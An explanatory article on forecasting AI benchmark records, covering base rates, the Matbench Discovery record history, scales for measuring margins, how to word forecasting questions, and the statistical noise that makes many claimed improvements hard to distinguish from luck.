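# Forecasting AI records on science benchmarks: how often they are beaten, and by how much

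## Benchmarks, records and base rates

An AI benchmark is a fixed test, with a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. The record, also called the state of the art, is the best score reported so far. Forecasting a record means estimating the chance that some system will beat that score, often by a stated amount, before a stated date. Forecasters usually start with how often records on similar tests were beaten in the past, and by how much.

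These estimates have practical uses. Benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and now coordinate whole research programmes, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), so a laboratory planning its next project has reason to ask where scores will be in two years. Benchmarks will also help officials decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). On prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, a question about a benchmark score looks easy to settle.

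### One benchmark up close

Materials scientists looking for better batteries or solar cells have far more candidate crystals than they can check. The standard check, a quantum-mechanical calculation called density functional theory, takes a lot of supercomputer time, so they want a fast model to rule out unpromising candidates first. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models do this. A model receives 215,488 candidate crystals and has to pick out the stable ones, meaning roughly those for which no known competing material, or mix of materials, made of the same elements has a lower energy. The correct answers come from density functional theory, which classified 32,942 of the crystals, about 15%, as stable.

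The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number, and a careless choice would mislead here. A model that called every crystal unstable would be right 85% of the time and would find nothing. Riebesell and colleagues therefore rank models by a score called F1. It combines precision P, the share of the crystals a model calls stable that are in fact stable, with recall R, the share of all the stable crystals that the model finds:

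F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One early leader had a precision of 0.771 and a recall of 0.864, which gives an F1 of 0.815. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing scores 0.185.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, a study of record-breaking in nine fields, write the record after n attempts as a running maximum, max{x₁, …, xₙ}. An attempt sets a new record only if it scores higher than every attempt before it. The margin is the amount by which the new record exceeds the old one, on a stated scale. The public leaderboard at Matbench Discovery dates its entries, so anyone can rebuild the history. These are the F1 records among the 49 models it displayed in November 2026:

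| Date | Model | F1 | Margin over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | M3GNet | 0.569 | – |
| March 2023 | CHGNet | 0.613 | 0.044 |
| July 2023 | MACE-MP-0 | 0.669 | 0.056 |
| February 2024 | NequIP-GNoME | 0.829 | 0.160 |
| 11 October 2024 | ORB v2 MPA | 0.880 | 0.051 |
| 18 October 2024 | eqV2 M | 0.917 | 0.037 |
| March 2025 | eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.925 | 0.008 |
| April 2026 | EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM | 0.931 | 0.006 |
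| October 2026 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.935 | 0.004 |

The record depends on which training data the rules allow. In December 2024 Riebesell and colleagues gave the state of the art as an F1 score of 0.815, while the leaderboard now shows 0.917 for the same autumn. Both figures are correct. The lower one comes from a comparison limited to models trained on a single approved database, and the higher-scoring model had trained on far more data. The record depends just as much on the metric. The leaderboard now ranks models by a combined score, half of which is F1 and most of the rest a measure of how well a model predicts vibrations and heat flow in crystals. On that score eqV2 M, which held the F1 record in October 2024, ranks 42nd out of 49.

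Claims of state-of-the-art results are also much more common than records. *Position* (2026) reports that the share of papers making this claim in their abstracts often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences, and argues that such language regularly goes beyond the evidence. Because these claims are not a reliable guide to records, forecasters have to build their history from dated scores on a single test.

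Margins on different benchmarks are also hard to compare. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes research on image-recognition benchmarks which found that model rankings largely carry over from one dataset to another, but scores do not. So a gain of 0.05 in F1 on a crystal benchmark doesn't directly show how hard it would be to gain five percentage points on a physics exam.

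### Two kinds of record-setting system

The models in the table belong to the first of two families, task predictors, which are built for a particular problem. Their builders designed them to predict how atoms behave and entered them in a contest that tests this. Other task predictors include protein structure predictors, which take a protein's chemical sequence and return its three-dimensional shape, and AI weather models, which use the current state of the atmosphere to forecast next week's weather. A group beats a record by working on that particular problem and submitting the result, so the pace depends on how many groups care about the problem and what data they have.

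The other family is general language models, which companies train on large amounts of text and release as products, rather than building them for a specific scientific task. Evaluators then test them on existing exams. A common one is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. GPT-6 Astra leads the list in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the exam. Its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is now an archive of 138 models, retired because of saturation, which means the benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish the best systems.

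The two families differ in when records fall and in how much is known about the models' training data. A language model usually sets a record as a by-product of its release, so the timing depends on the release schedules of a handful of companies, and one new model can take the record on several exams in the same week. Counting those as several independent events would overstate the evidence. Matbench Discovery lists the training data of nearly every entry, whereas language models learn from huge scrapes of the internet. The Max Planck essay points out that evaluators neither know nor control what was in those scrapes, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

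### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. For example, someone asking in November 2021 whether Joe Biden would finish the presidential term he began that January could use the 58 earlier US presidential terms as the reference class. The president who began the term also finished it in 49 of them, which gives a base rate of 84%.

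Other reference classes give different estimates. Biden had already served 288 days, and five of the nine presidents who fell short had left office by that point in their terms. Excluding those five raises the rate to 49 out of 53, or 92%. Men of 78, Biden's age at the time, die at a rate of about 5% a year, which gives roughly an 85% chance of surviving the remaining three years and a bit. Biden did finish the term, but none of these numbers is *the* probability. The logician John Venn described the trade-off in 1876, in a passage that Beck quotes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*. A narrower class resembles the case at hand more closely, but a class that is too narrow has too few cases to give a reliable rate. The same trade-off applies to AI records. "All AI benchmarks" is a large class, but it includes many tests that look nothing like crystal stability, whereas "F1 records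 on Matbench Discovery that started from above 0.9" is much more specific and has only three members.

It helps to start with the base rate, crude as it is, mostly because people who start with the details tend never to get to it. Beck describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants personality sketches of people drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. They used those proportions correctly when asked about a person picked at random, but when given a sketch, they judged by it and largely ignored the proportions. To counter this, superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, look up the general frequency first and only then adjust it for the particulars, as a passage in Econlib's *Outside First*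 (2015) describes.

There is decent but indirect evidence that using base rates helps. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that forecasters given less than an hour of training were 6 to 11% more accurate than an untrained control group across four years of geopolitical tournaments. Comparison classes were the first of ten items on the training's checklist, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone. Trained forecasters also noted which techniques they had used on each question. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, using comparison classes correlated with accuracy, while using post-mortems correlated with inaccuracy. The correlation for comparison classes may arise because careful people are more likely to look for them.

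Forecasting from a count of past records also avoids having to guess who will set the next one. Models from Meta, which can spend enormous computing resources on training, long dominated the Matbench Discovery leaderboard. Then a Swiss university laboratory took the top position, as EPFL's *A new reference model for machine learning-driven materials discovery* announced. Even a detailed study of Meta's plans would not have helped a forecaster predict that record.

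Still, a base rate for records is less fixed than the share of redheads in a population. Beck compares it to North Korean missile tests. If the country tested a missile in 5% of past years, 5% is a sensible starting estimate for next year, but there is no fixed 5% chance, because governments decide when to test. Companies likewise decide when to train and release models. Forecasters therefore need to keep checking whether the conditions that produced the old rate have changed dramatically. Beck gives the example of inflation. Before the pandemic, annual inflation had topped 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, which suggested a chance of it happening again somewhere between 0 and 20%. When prices surged after the pandemic hit, forecasters who had stayed close to the old rate, including Beck, failed to predict the surge. Beck still advises keeping the base rate when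 in doubt.

Some changes in a benchmark's conditions are visible in its scores. The F1 record in the table rose by 0.248 during 2024 to reach 0.917. That left only 0.083 before the maximum, so the record could not rise by as much again, and over the next two years it rose by only 0.018. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) provides more general evidence for favouring the recent past. It compares two simple ways of predicting scores in the next period, averaging all earlier scores and repeating the latest one. Repeating the latest score cut the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and about a fifth for monthly ones.

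### Whether, when and by how much

To answer a question like "will an AI system beat the record by 0.05 before July?", a forecaster does better to estimate separately whether a new record will come at all, when it will come, and how large the gain will be.

On an active benchmark, it is often easier to forecast whether the record will be beaten than by how much. Matbench Discovery has had at least one new F1 record in every calendar year from 2023 to 2026. But only three of the eight new records in the table beat the previous record by 0.05 or more, and all three date from 2023 or 2024.

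The timing of records is harder to forecast, because records bunch. The average arrival rate in the table is about two a year, but the gaps are irregular. Two records came a week apart in October 2024, the next took five months, and the one after that nearly thirteen. Yin and Wang find the same pattern almost everywhere in a set of 6.7 thousand tasks, which includes 385 AI benchmarks as well as superconductors, protein structures and motor racing. Most attempts fall in long stretches without a record, and the longer a stretch has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on, so an old record is not "due" to fall. However, Yin and Wang count the wait in attempts, while bets are set by calendar date, so a rush of new entrants can shorten a wait in months without changing it in attempts.

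Many bets go wrong because "by how much" can mean two things. A single jump is the gain of one new result over the previous record. A cumulative gain is the total gain over today's record by a given date, however many results contribute to it. The two are equal if the record is beaten only once in the period, as in 2025. Otherwise the cumulative gain is larger, and the difference grows with the length of the period and the number of new records.

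A bet that AI will "improve the record by at least 0.20" within a year could refer to the cumulative gain or to a single jump. The F1 record stood at 0.669 on 1 January 2024. A bet made that day on the cumulative gain would have required a score of 0.869 and would have won on 11 October, when ORB v2 MPA reached 0.880, only 0.051 above the previous record. A bet on a single jump would have lost, since the largest that year was 0.160, in February. Forecasters can confuse the two even when the bet is clearly worded. Someone who estimates the chance of a cumulative gain from a list of single jumps will find no jump of 0.20 in the table and put the chance close to zero, although the record rose by 0.248 in 2024.

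## Wording the question and choosing a scale for the margin

People who disagree about the current record will also disagree about how far a new system has beaten it. In the winter of 2024–25 an online survey asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, an interim report on the survey (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), gave a record of 55% that rose to 62% during December 2024. OpenAI had also announced 71.7% for its unreleased o3 model, but the organisers refused to count that score because it was the best of five attempts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 80.9%. The record therefore rose by 25.9, 18.9 or 9.2 percentage points, depending on whether the starting score is 55%,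 62% or 71.7%.

The starting score is sometimes wrong. The organisers gave 35% as the record on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. It is therefore safer to ask whether a score will reach a stated level than whether it will beat "the current record" by a stated amount. A mistake about the record may still mislead forecasters, but it can't change how the question is resolved.

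### Four scales for the margin

Suppose a new system raises the record from p₁ to p₂, where p is the share of the test answered correctly. The simplest scale is absolute points:

p₂ − p₁

Anyone can check a margin in percentage points against a leaderboard, so this scale suits the wording of a bet. It is less useful for comparing gains, because a record of 50% can rise by 50 points and a record of 95% by only five.

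The relative cut in error is the share of the remaining mistakes that the new system eliminates:

(p₂ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

Near the top of a test, the relative reduction in error rate is often what users care about, since someone who checks every answer by hand will find half as many mistakes at 97.5% as at 95%. Near the bottom, even a system that doubled a record of 2% would cut the error rate by only about 2%.

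The log-odds gain works at both ends. The odds, p/(1−p), are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the gain is the change in their natural logarithm:

ln(p₂/(1−p₂)) − ln(p₁/(1−p₁))

At 95% a system gives 19 right answers for each wrong one, and at 97.5% it gives 39. The odds slightly more than double, a gain of 0.72 in log-odds, and going from 2.5% to 5% is the same gain. The Rasch model, a simple model from educational testing, gives this scale some theoretical support. In that model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. If every question were equally hard, the same log-odds gain would mean the same gain in ability wherever it started.

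Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and some of their answer keys contain mistakes, so this is only an approximation. The log-odds gain is also very sensitive to small differences in scores near 0% or 100%. The record on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, went from 2% to a reported 24% in December 2024, a log-odds gain of 2.74. If the old record had been 1%, the gain would have been 3.44.

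The last scale, years of progress, divides a gain by r, the average yearly gain before it:

(p₂ − p₁) / r

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a worked example. A technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five years, so the development came 95 years early. Expressing the gain in years removes the original units, so records for predicting crystals can be compared with records for forecasting weather. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi used the same idea informally when he called a 2018 advance in protein structure prediction "two CASPs in one", after the field's contest, which is held every two years.

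The answer depends heavily on the period used to calculate r. The latest record F1 score on Matbench Discovery, the crystal-stability benchmark, beat the previous one by 0.004. That is about five months of progress at the average pace since October 2024, but two weeks at the average pace since September 2022, which includes the rapid gains of 2024. The answer also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of at least ten years in the tonnage of British warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

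This table shows the same three gains on all four scales. The last column assumes that each record had been rising by five points a year.

| Change in record | Absolute points | Relative cut in error | Log-odds gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 80% to 85% | 5 | 25% | 0.35 | 1 |
| 95% to 97.5% | 2.5 | 50% | 0.72 | 0.5 |

The smallest gain in percentage points is the largest in log-odds. A forecaster who applies past point gains from the middle of the scale to a record of 95% will forecast far too large a gain.

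For tests scored by the share of right answers, it makes sense to word the bet as a score but study past records in log-odds. To convert a log-odds gain back to a score, the current odds are multiplied by e raised to the gain, and the result is divided by one plus itself. If the record is 90% and past records typically brought a gain of 0.35, the odds rise from 9 to about 12.8, which gives a score of 92.7%. Reaching 95% would take a gain of 0.75, or roughly two typical records.

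### Metrics without a ceiling at 100%

Many scientific benchmarks measure the size of a model's errors instead of counting right answers. A model that predicts the energy of a crystal, for example, is scored by its mean error, in a unit such as millielectronvolts per atom. A perfect score is zero, but the error has no upper limit, so there is no share p to put into the log-odds formula. The relative cut in error, (e₁ − e₂)/e₁, still works, where e₁ and e₂ are the old and new errors. Reducing the error from 30 to 24 is a cut of 20%.

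Relative cuts in error do not add up over several records. Two successive cuts of 20% leave 64% of the original error, so the cumulative cut is 36%. Forecasters interested in cumulative gains can instead use ln(e₁/e₂), where e₁ is the old error and e₂ is the new one. This is 0.223 for each cut and 0.446 for both. It also allows a rough comparison with tests that have a ceiling, because near the ceiling it almost matches the change in log-odds. For example, raising a score from 95% to 97.5% halves the error, which is a gain of 0.69 on this scale and 0.72 in log-odds.

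Weather forecasters often measure how many days ahead a forecast stays useful, meaning its accuracy stays above a fixed threshold. Days are a natural unit, so the gain can be left in days or converted to years of progress for comparison with other fields. If the useful range had been growing by one day per decade, an extra half-day would be five years of progress. The question has to name the threshold, the region and the quantity forecast, such as air pressure or temperature, because changing any of them changes the number of days.

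Some benchmarks have a ceiling that isn't obvious. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, consists of seven open-ended machine learning tasks scored in very different units. METR puts them on one scale, where the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1, then averages across tasks. Scores can exceed 1, and the best at the end of 2025 was 1.13. But each task has an estimated limit, and Epoch AI calculates that these limits average 1.82. Some people in the survey forecast more than that, probably because they never looked at the limits.

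Some scores, such as F1, run from 0 to 1 but aren't the share of answers that are right. The log-odds formula still works for them and accounts for the shrinking room for improvement near 1, but the result can't be interpreted in terms of right answers per wrong answer.

### Rules that decide the outcome

Even experienced question-writers sometimes get the wording wrong. Metaculus, a forecasting site with professional staff, annuls roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch. In questions about benchmarks, a few choices cause most of the problems.

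A test may change while a forecasting question about it is open. OSWorld measures how well AI systems carry out everyday computer tasks, and its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so people who had forecast a rise from 24.5% had based their predictions on an earlier version. The survey's RE-Bench question specified all seven tasks, but the score used to settle it covered only five. The organisers worded the Cybench question better, limiting it to the 40 tasks published in August 2024.

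A question should also take its starting and final scores from the same source, because a developer's paper and an independent leaderboard can report different scores for the same model. This led to a long argument on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* OpenAI had reported 32% for its o3-mini model, running inside the company's own software with code tools, and an earlier market had been settled on that figure. One trader objected that it was more than double Epoch AI's result for the model. The survey had a similar problem. Its starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI, but its final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for the starting model was 18.7%. The gap is often much smaller. On GPQA Diamond, the science exam, Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%.

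Allowing repeated attempts can raise a score a lot. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that by October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath had solved 29% of the problems, while all the runs by various models had together solved 57%. Pass@k scoring gives a system k tries at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any try is right. If a system has a 30% chance on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Manifold's rules excluded pass@k on the grounds that mathematicians have to commit to one answer, but the survey accepted a best-of-128 score on RE-Bench, where METR had also graded human engineers on the best of several runs.

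By contrast, a system that makes many attempts and picks the most common answer does so without seeing the answer key, as does an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. It is therefore reasonable to allow both, provided the system submits one final answer.

A question also needs a rule on extra training data, because Matbench Discovery had two records in late 2024, depending on which data the rules allowed. Metaculus limited one question, on the language-modelling test WikiText-103, to models "not trained on extra data" (Metaculus, 2021) and opened another, on image recognition, to "all models" (Metaculus, 2021).

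Cost limits are hard to enforce. Manifold's FrontierMath rules excluded any system whose computing cost more than paying a human to do the same work. Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so Binksmith and colleagues had to list o3's FrontierMath score as unconfirmed. Unless the developer or leaderboard publishes costs, it is better to leave the limit out.

If a laboratory announces a score for a model it hasn't released, it may be unclear whether the score counts. Metaculus (2024) avoided this ambiguity by asking which laboratory would have the best "publicly available model" on the MMLU exam. This rule lets outsiders check the result, but it also makes the forecast depend partly on when laboratories release their models.

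When a contest takes months to grade, the date of a record can be ambiguous. CASP's *16th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2024) describes collecting predictions for CASP16, the 2024 round of the protein structure contest, from May to mid-September and evaluating them as the experimental answers became available. A record-breaking prediction submitted in August might not have a published score until months later, so a bet with an autumn deadline could be resolved either way unless it says whether the submission date or the publication date counts.

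### Three Metaculus questions

One question asked for the best "average precision (AP)" on COCO, a collection of photographs in which models have to locate objects. Metaculus (2021) resolved it as "Ambiguous". Two days before opening it, Metaculus had opened a question with almost the same title that asked for "box average precision (box AP)", and that one resolved at 63.3. Researchers score COCO models both on the boxes they draw around objects and on the exact outlines they trace, so "average precision" alone could mean either. The question may have failed because it left out the word "box", or Metaculus may have withdrawn it as a duplicate. Even the more specific wording could lead to a dispute, because papers report results on two different sets of COCO images.

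The Metaculus question *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) did not specify which version of GPQA counted. GPQA has extended, main and Diamond sets, of which Diamond is the smallest. The question resolved at 87.7, the score OpenAI had announced for o3 on Diamond months before releasing the model. Forecasters who had predicted the score on the main set, or assumed that only released models counted, could reasonably have complained. Traders did argue over the sets on Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*. Its description used 74% on the extended set as the human standard, and one trader maintained that models could meet it on the main or Diamond set instead.

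On 18 March 2025 Metaculus (2025) asked for the best AI score on "the full Humanity's Last Exam", a broad test of expert knowledge, before 2026. "Full" could mean that the score covers image questions as well as text, or that it covers every question in the original exam. The second reading became a problem sixteen days later, when Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) announced a final version of 2,500 questions, after the maintainers removed errors and questions that were easy to answer with a web search. Scale AI found that models scored about the same on the new version, so the change probably mattered little. Web access could matter more. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* disagreed about whether a model that searches the web is still relying on its own knowledge.

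### From a vague question to a resolvable one

Vague rules often leave the decision to unnamed judges. Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* required a score to have the "rough consensus of AI experts", without saying who they were. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is much better. It names the dashboard and column from which staff will read the score, specifies the date and hour, and gives the record at the start.

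Take the question "Will AI make a big leap in finding stable crystals next year?" The Matbench Discovery record is an F1 of 0.935. A rise to 0.945 would close about 15% of the gap to a perfect score, more than any single record has closed since 2024, so it is a fair reading of "big leap". A resolvable version would be:

> Will the highest F1 score on the public Matbench Discovery leaderboard be at least 0.945 at 17:00 UTC on 31 December 2027? The record on 5 December 2026 was 0.935, held by DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT. Only scores on the test set of 215,488 crystals count, to the three decimal places the leaderboard displays. The rise may come from one new record or several. Models may use any training data the leaderboard's rules allow, and an ensemble counts if it appears as a single entry. Developers may submit any number of models, using any amount of compute, and need not release them. A score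 counts if it is on the leaderboard at the deadline, whatever its submission date. Scores that appear only in a paper do not count. If the maintainers change the test set or the leaderboard goes offline before the deadline, the last copy archived before that happened determines the outcome.

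## How large an improvement must be to count as real

A "significant" improvement on a benchmark can mean one that is too large to be luck, large enough to matter to scientists, or large compared with earlier gains on the same benchmark. A forecaster can check for luck and usefulness from a single result, but needs a full history of records to compare it with earlier gains.

A bet on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard is settled by the displayed score, even if luck contributed to it. Luck still matters to the forecaster because, on a noisy benchmark, a system can beat the record without being better than earlier ones, and a record set largely by luck is harder for the next system to beat.

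### Luck in the choice of questions

An exam is a sample of the questions its writers could have asked. A system that would get 90% on an unlimited supply of such questions might get 88% or 92% on the ones that happen to be in the test. The standard error is the typical size of this gap. For a test of n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

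√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share answered correctly. On a 198-question exam such as GPQA Diamond, a score of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of the time a score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a result of 90% is compatible with anything from about 86% to 94%.

Comparing two systems is harder because both scores contain errors. If the systems answered different sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 3.0 points. The scores would have to differ by 1.96 times that, about 6 points or twelve questions, to be distinguishable at the 95% level. Two equally good systems would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

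A smaller gap is enough when both systems answer the same questions, as they usually do. An easy set of questions raises both scores, so much of the luck cancels out. A paired comparison therefore counts only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the old record is 176 right answers out of 198 and a new system gets 184, a gain of 4 percentage points. If the two differ on only ten questions, the new system must have got nine of them right. If the systems were equally good, each of those questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 9–1 would happen about 2% of the time, so the gain is probably real. If they differ on 18 questions, the split is 13–5. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about 10% of the time, so it is much less convincing.

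Forecasters often have only the two models' total scores. For such cases, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models: on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. On the 198-question exam, a gap of about 4 points, rather than 6, would then be enough to count as real.

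All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

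Matbench Discovery has far less of this problem because it tests models on 215,488 crystals. If the crystals were independent, an F1 score near 0.935 would have a standard error of roughly 0.001, so the choice of crystals would be unlikely to explain even the latest margin of 0.004. But many of the crystals are variants of one another with different elements swapped in, so the real standard error is somewhat larger.

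### Variation between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. Averaging over repeated tries reduces this noise, but not the noise from which questions happen to be on the test. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The smallest detectable difference between two models is 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with a paired one, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

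Only variation in the answers can change the outcome of a bet on a fixed set of questions. Whether the questions were a fair sample of the subject doesn't affect the bet, but it matters to someone who wants to know if the new system is better at chemistry.

Training adds more noise. A developer who trains the same model twice, changing only the random seed that sets its starting values and the order of its training data, will usually get two different scores. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a language model tested on 1,000 items had a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which covered several machine learning tasks, found that the choice of data was the largest source of variance and that starting values generally contributed less than half as much.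 Forecasters therefore can't assume a standard ratio between training noise and sampling error.

Ignoring this noise leads people to credit changes that do nothing. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an analysis of 693 runs of identical code on a benchmark for training a language model quickly. A referee who tested each change with a single run and accepted any that saved at least 64 training steps would approve about one in seven of the useless changes.

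Some developers report how much results vary between training runs. *PerturbCellRL* (2026) presents a model that predicts how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. On one dataset, its developers trained it three times, and every average gain over the previous method was at least 3.8 times the standard deviation between runs. A lucky training run is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. But the dataset has only seven test conditions, and retraining can't show whether the model would do as well on seven others. Developers of the largest language models usually can't provide even this evidence, because a second full training run would cost too much.

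### The best of many entries

A record is the highest of many scores, so it is more likely than the others to have been lucky. If ten equally good systems take a test and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above their true accuracy. On the 198-question exam, ten systems with a true accuracy of 90% would produce a "record" of about 93.3% on average. With a hundred systems, the best score would be about 2.5 standard errors too high.

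Larger tests reduce the problem without eliminating it. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, simulated 1,000 systems with a true accuracy of 90% on a test of 3,000 items. The best score averaged 91.7%. They then considered a new system whose true accuracy was high enough to count as significantly better in an ordinary comparison with one of the others. It had only a 10% chance of matching that 91.7%. A crowded leaderboard can therefore keep real progress from showing for a while, because a better system still has to beat the luckiest earlier score.

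The excess comes only from noise that the entries don't share. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores equally, so it gives the winner no advantage. Systems trained on similar data also tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expected excess for the best of ten falls from 1.5 standard errors to about 1.1. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation, a realistic amount of correlation reduced the best score from 91.7% to 91.4%. Real entries also differ in quality, which reduces the excess further because the weaker ones have little chance of winning by luck.

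In a 2024 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, 3,558 teams competed to predict obesity risk on a test of 13,840 cases. The top score was 91.16%, but its 95% confidence interval included the scores of 921 teams. Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best system's true accuracy was nearer 90.5%. This estimate is rough because it relies on assumptions about how the teams' true abilities were spread. Even without it, finishing first is weak evidence of having the best system, because so many teams scored within the interval.

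The same problem arises when a laboratory tries many versions of its own system and publishes the best. *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025) points out that 100 comparisons between equally good methods, each judged at the 5% level, will produce about five false discoveries. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Forecasters can rarely apply this correction because papers seldom mention the versions that failed.

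Sometimes, however, the best run has found a real improvement. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that tried to improve models on scientific benchmarks. On one benchmark, the big gain depended on a new formulation of the training objective, which the agent found in two of four runs. Anyone can now reuse that idea. If someone retrains and retests the resulting model, the best of four runs is a fair measure of the idea, but it is still a poor guide to how well the agent will do on its next run.

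### How often published claims hold up

Medical imaging has the most direct evidence on how often a claimed improvement could be luck. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, 126 on classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 on segmentation, or tracing the outline of an organ or tumour. More than 80% claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

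The typical gain was one percentage point of accuracy, on a typical test set of 500 images. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 500 images is 1.3 points, so the gain was smaller than the noise in a single score. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's top method was no better than the runner-up. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Fewer segmentation papers exceeded these thresholds, even though their test sets were much smaller (typically 62 images), because every pixel provides some information about the method's performance.

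A claim with a 6% chance of being wrong counts towards the 86% even though it is probably right, so these figures do not mean that 86% of the claims were false. The researchers also lacked the papers' raw results, so they estimated from other datasets how often two methods succeed on the same images. They tried higher and lower values and reached much the same conclusion. They calculate that a classification paper would need at least eight times the usual number of test images, or about 4,000, to support a claim of a one-point gain in accuracy.

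A gain that is far too large to be luck can still be misleading if the new system was compared with a weak baseline. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations describing fluids and related systems. Conventional numerical methods already solve these equations, so the appeal of machine learning is speed. Of 82 articles that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the conventional method.

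McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, since a conventional solver also gets faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. The conventional solver must be efficient for that problem. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles, or 79%, failed at least one condition. They then reproduced the results of ten articles and compared them with stronger conventional methods, which beat the machine learning method in seven cases. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simpler problems, not a random sample, and the fairness ratings are the judgement of two specialists. Still, the articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, as one would expect if weak baselines explained many of the very large ones.

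Time-series forecasting, which predicts quantities such as electricity use from their past values, has a similar problem. *Seeking SOTA*, a position paper by Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026), collected published results on a set of standard benchmarks. Plain autoregression, which the paper dates to 1951, predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones. On ETTh1, a benchmark of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, it had a lower error than a 2025 neural network at all four forecast lengths. Its error was 0.358 against the network's 0.361 for 96 hours ahead, and 0.424 against 0.467 for 720 hours.

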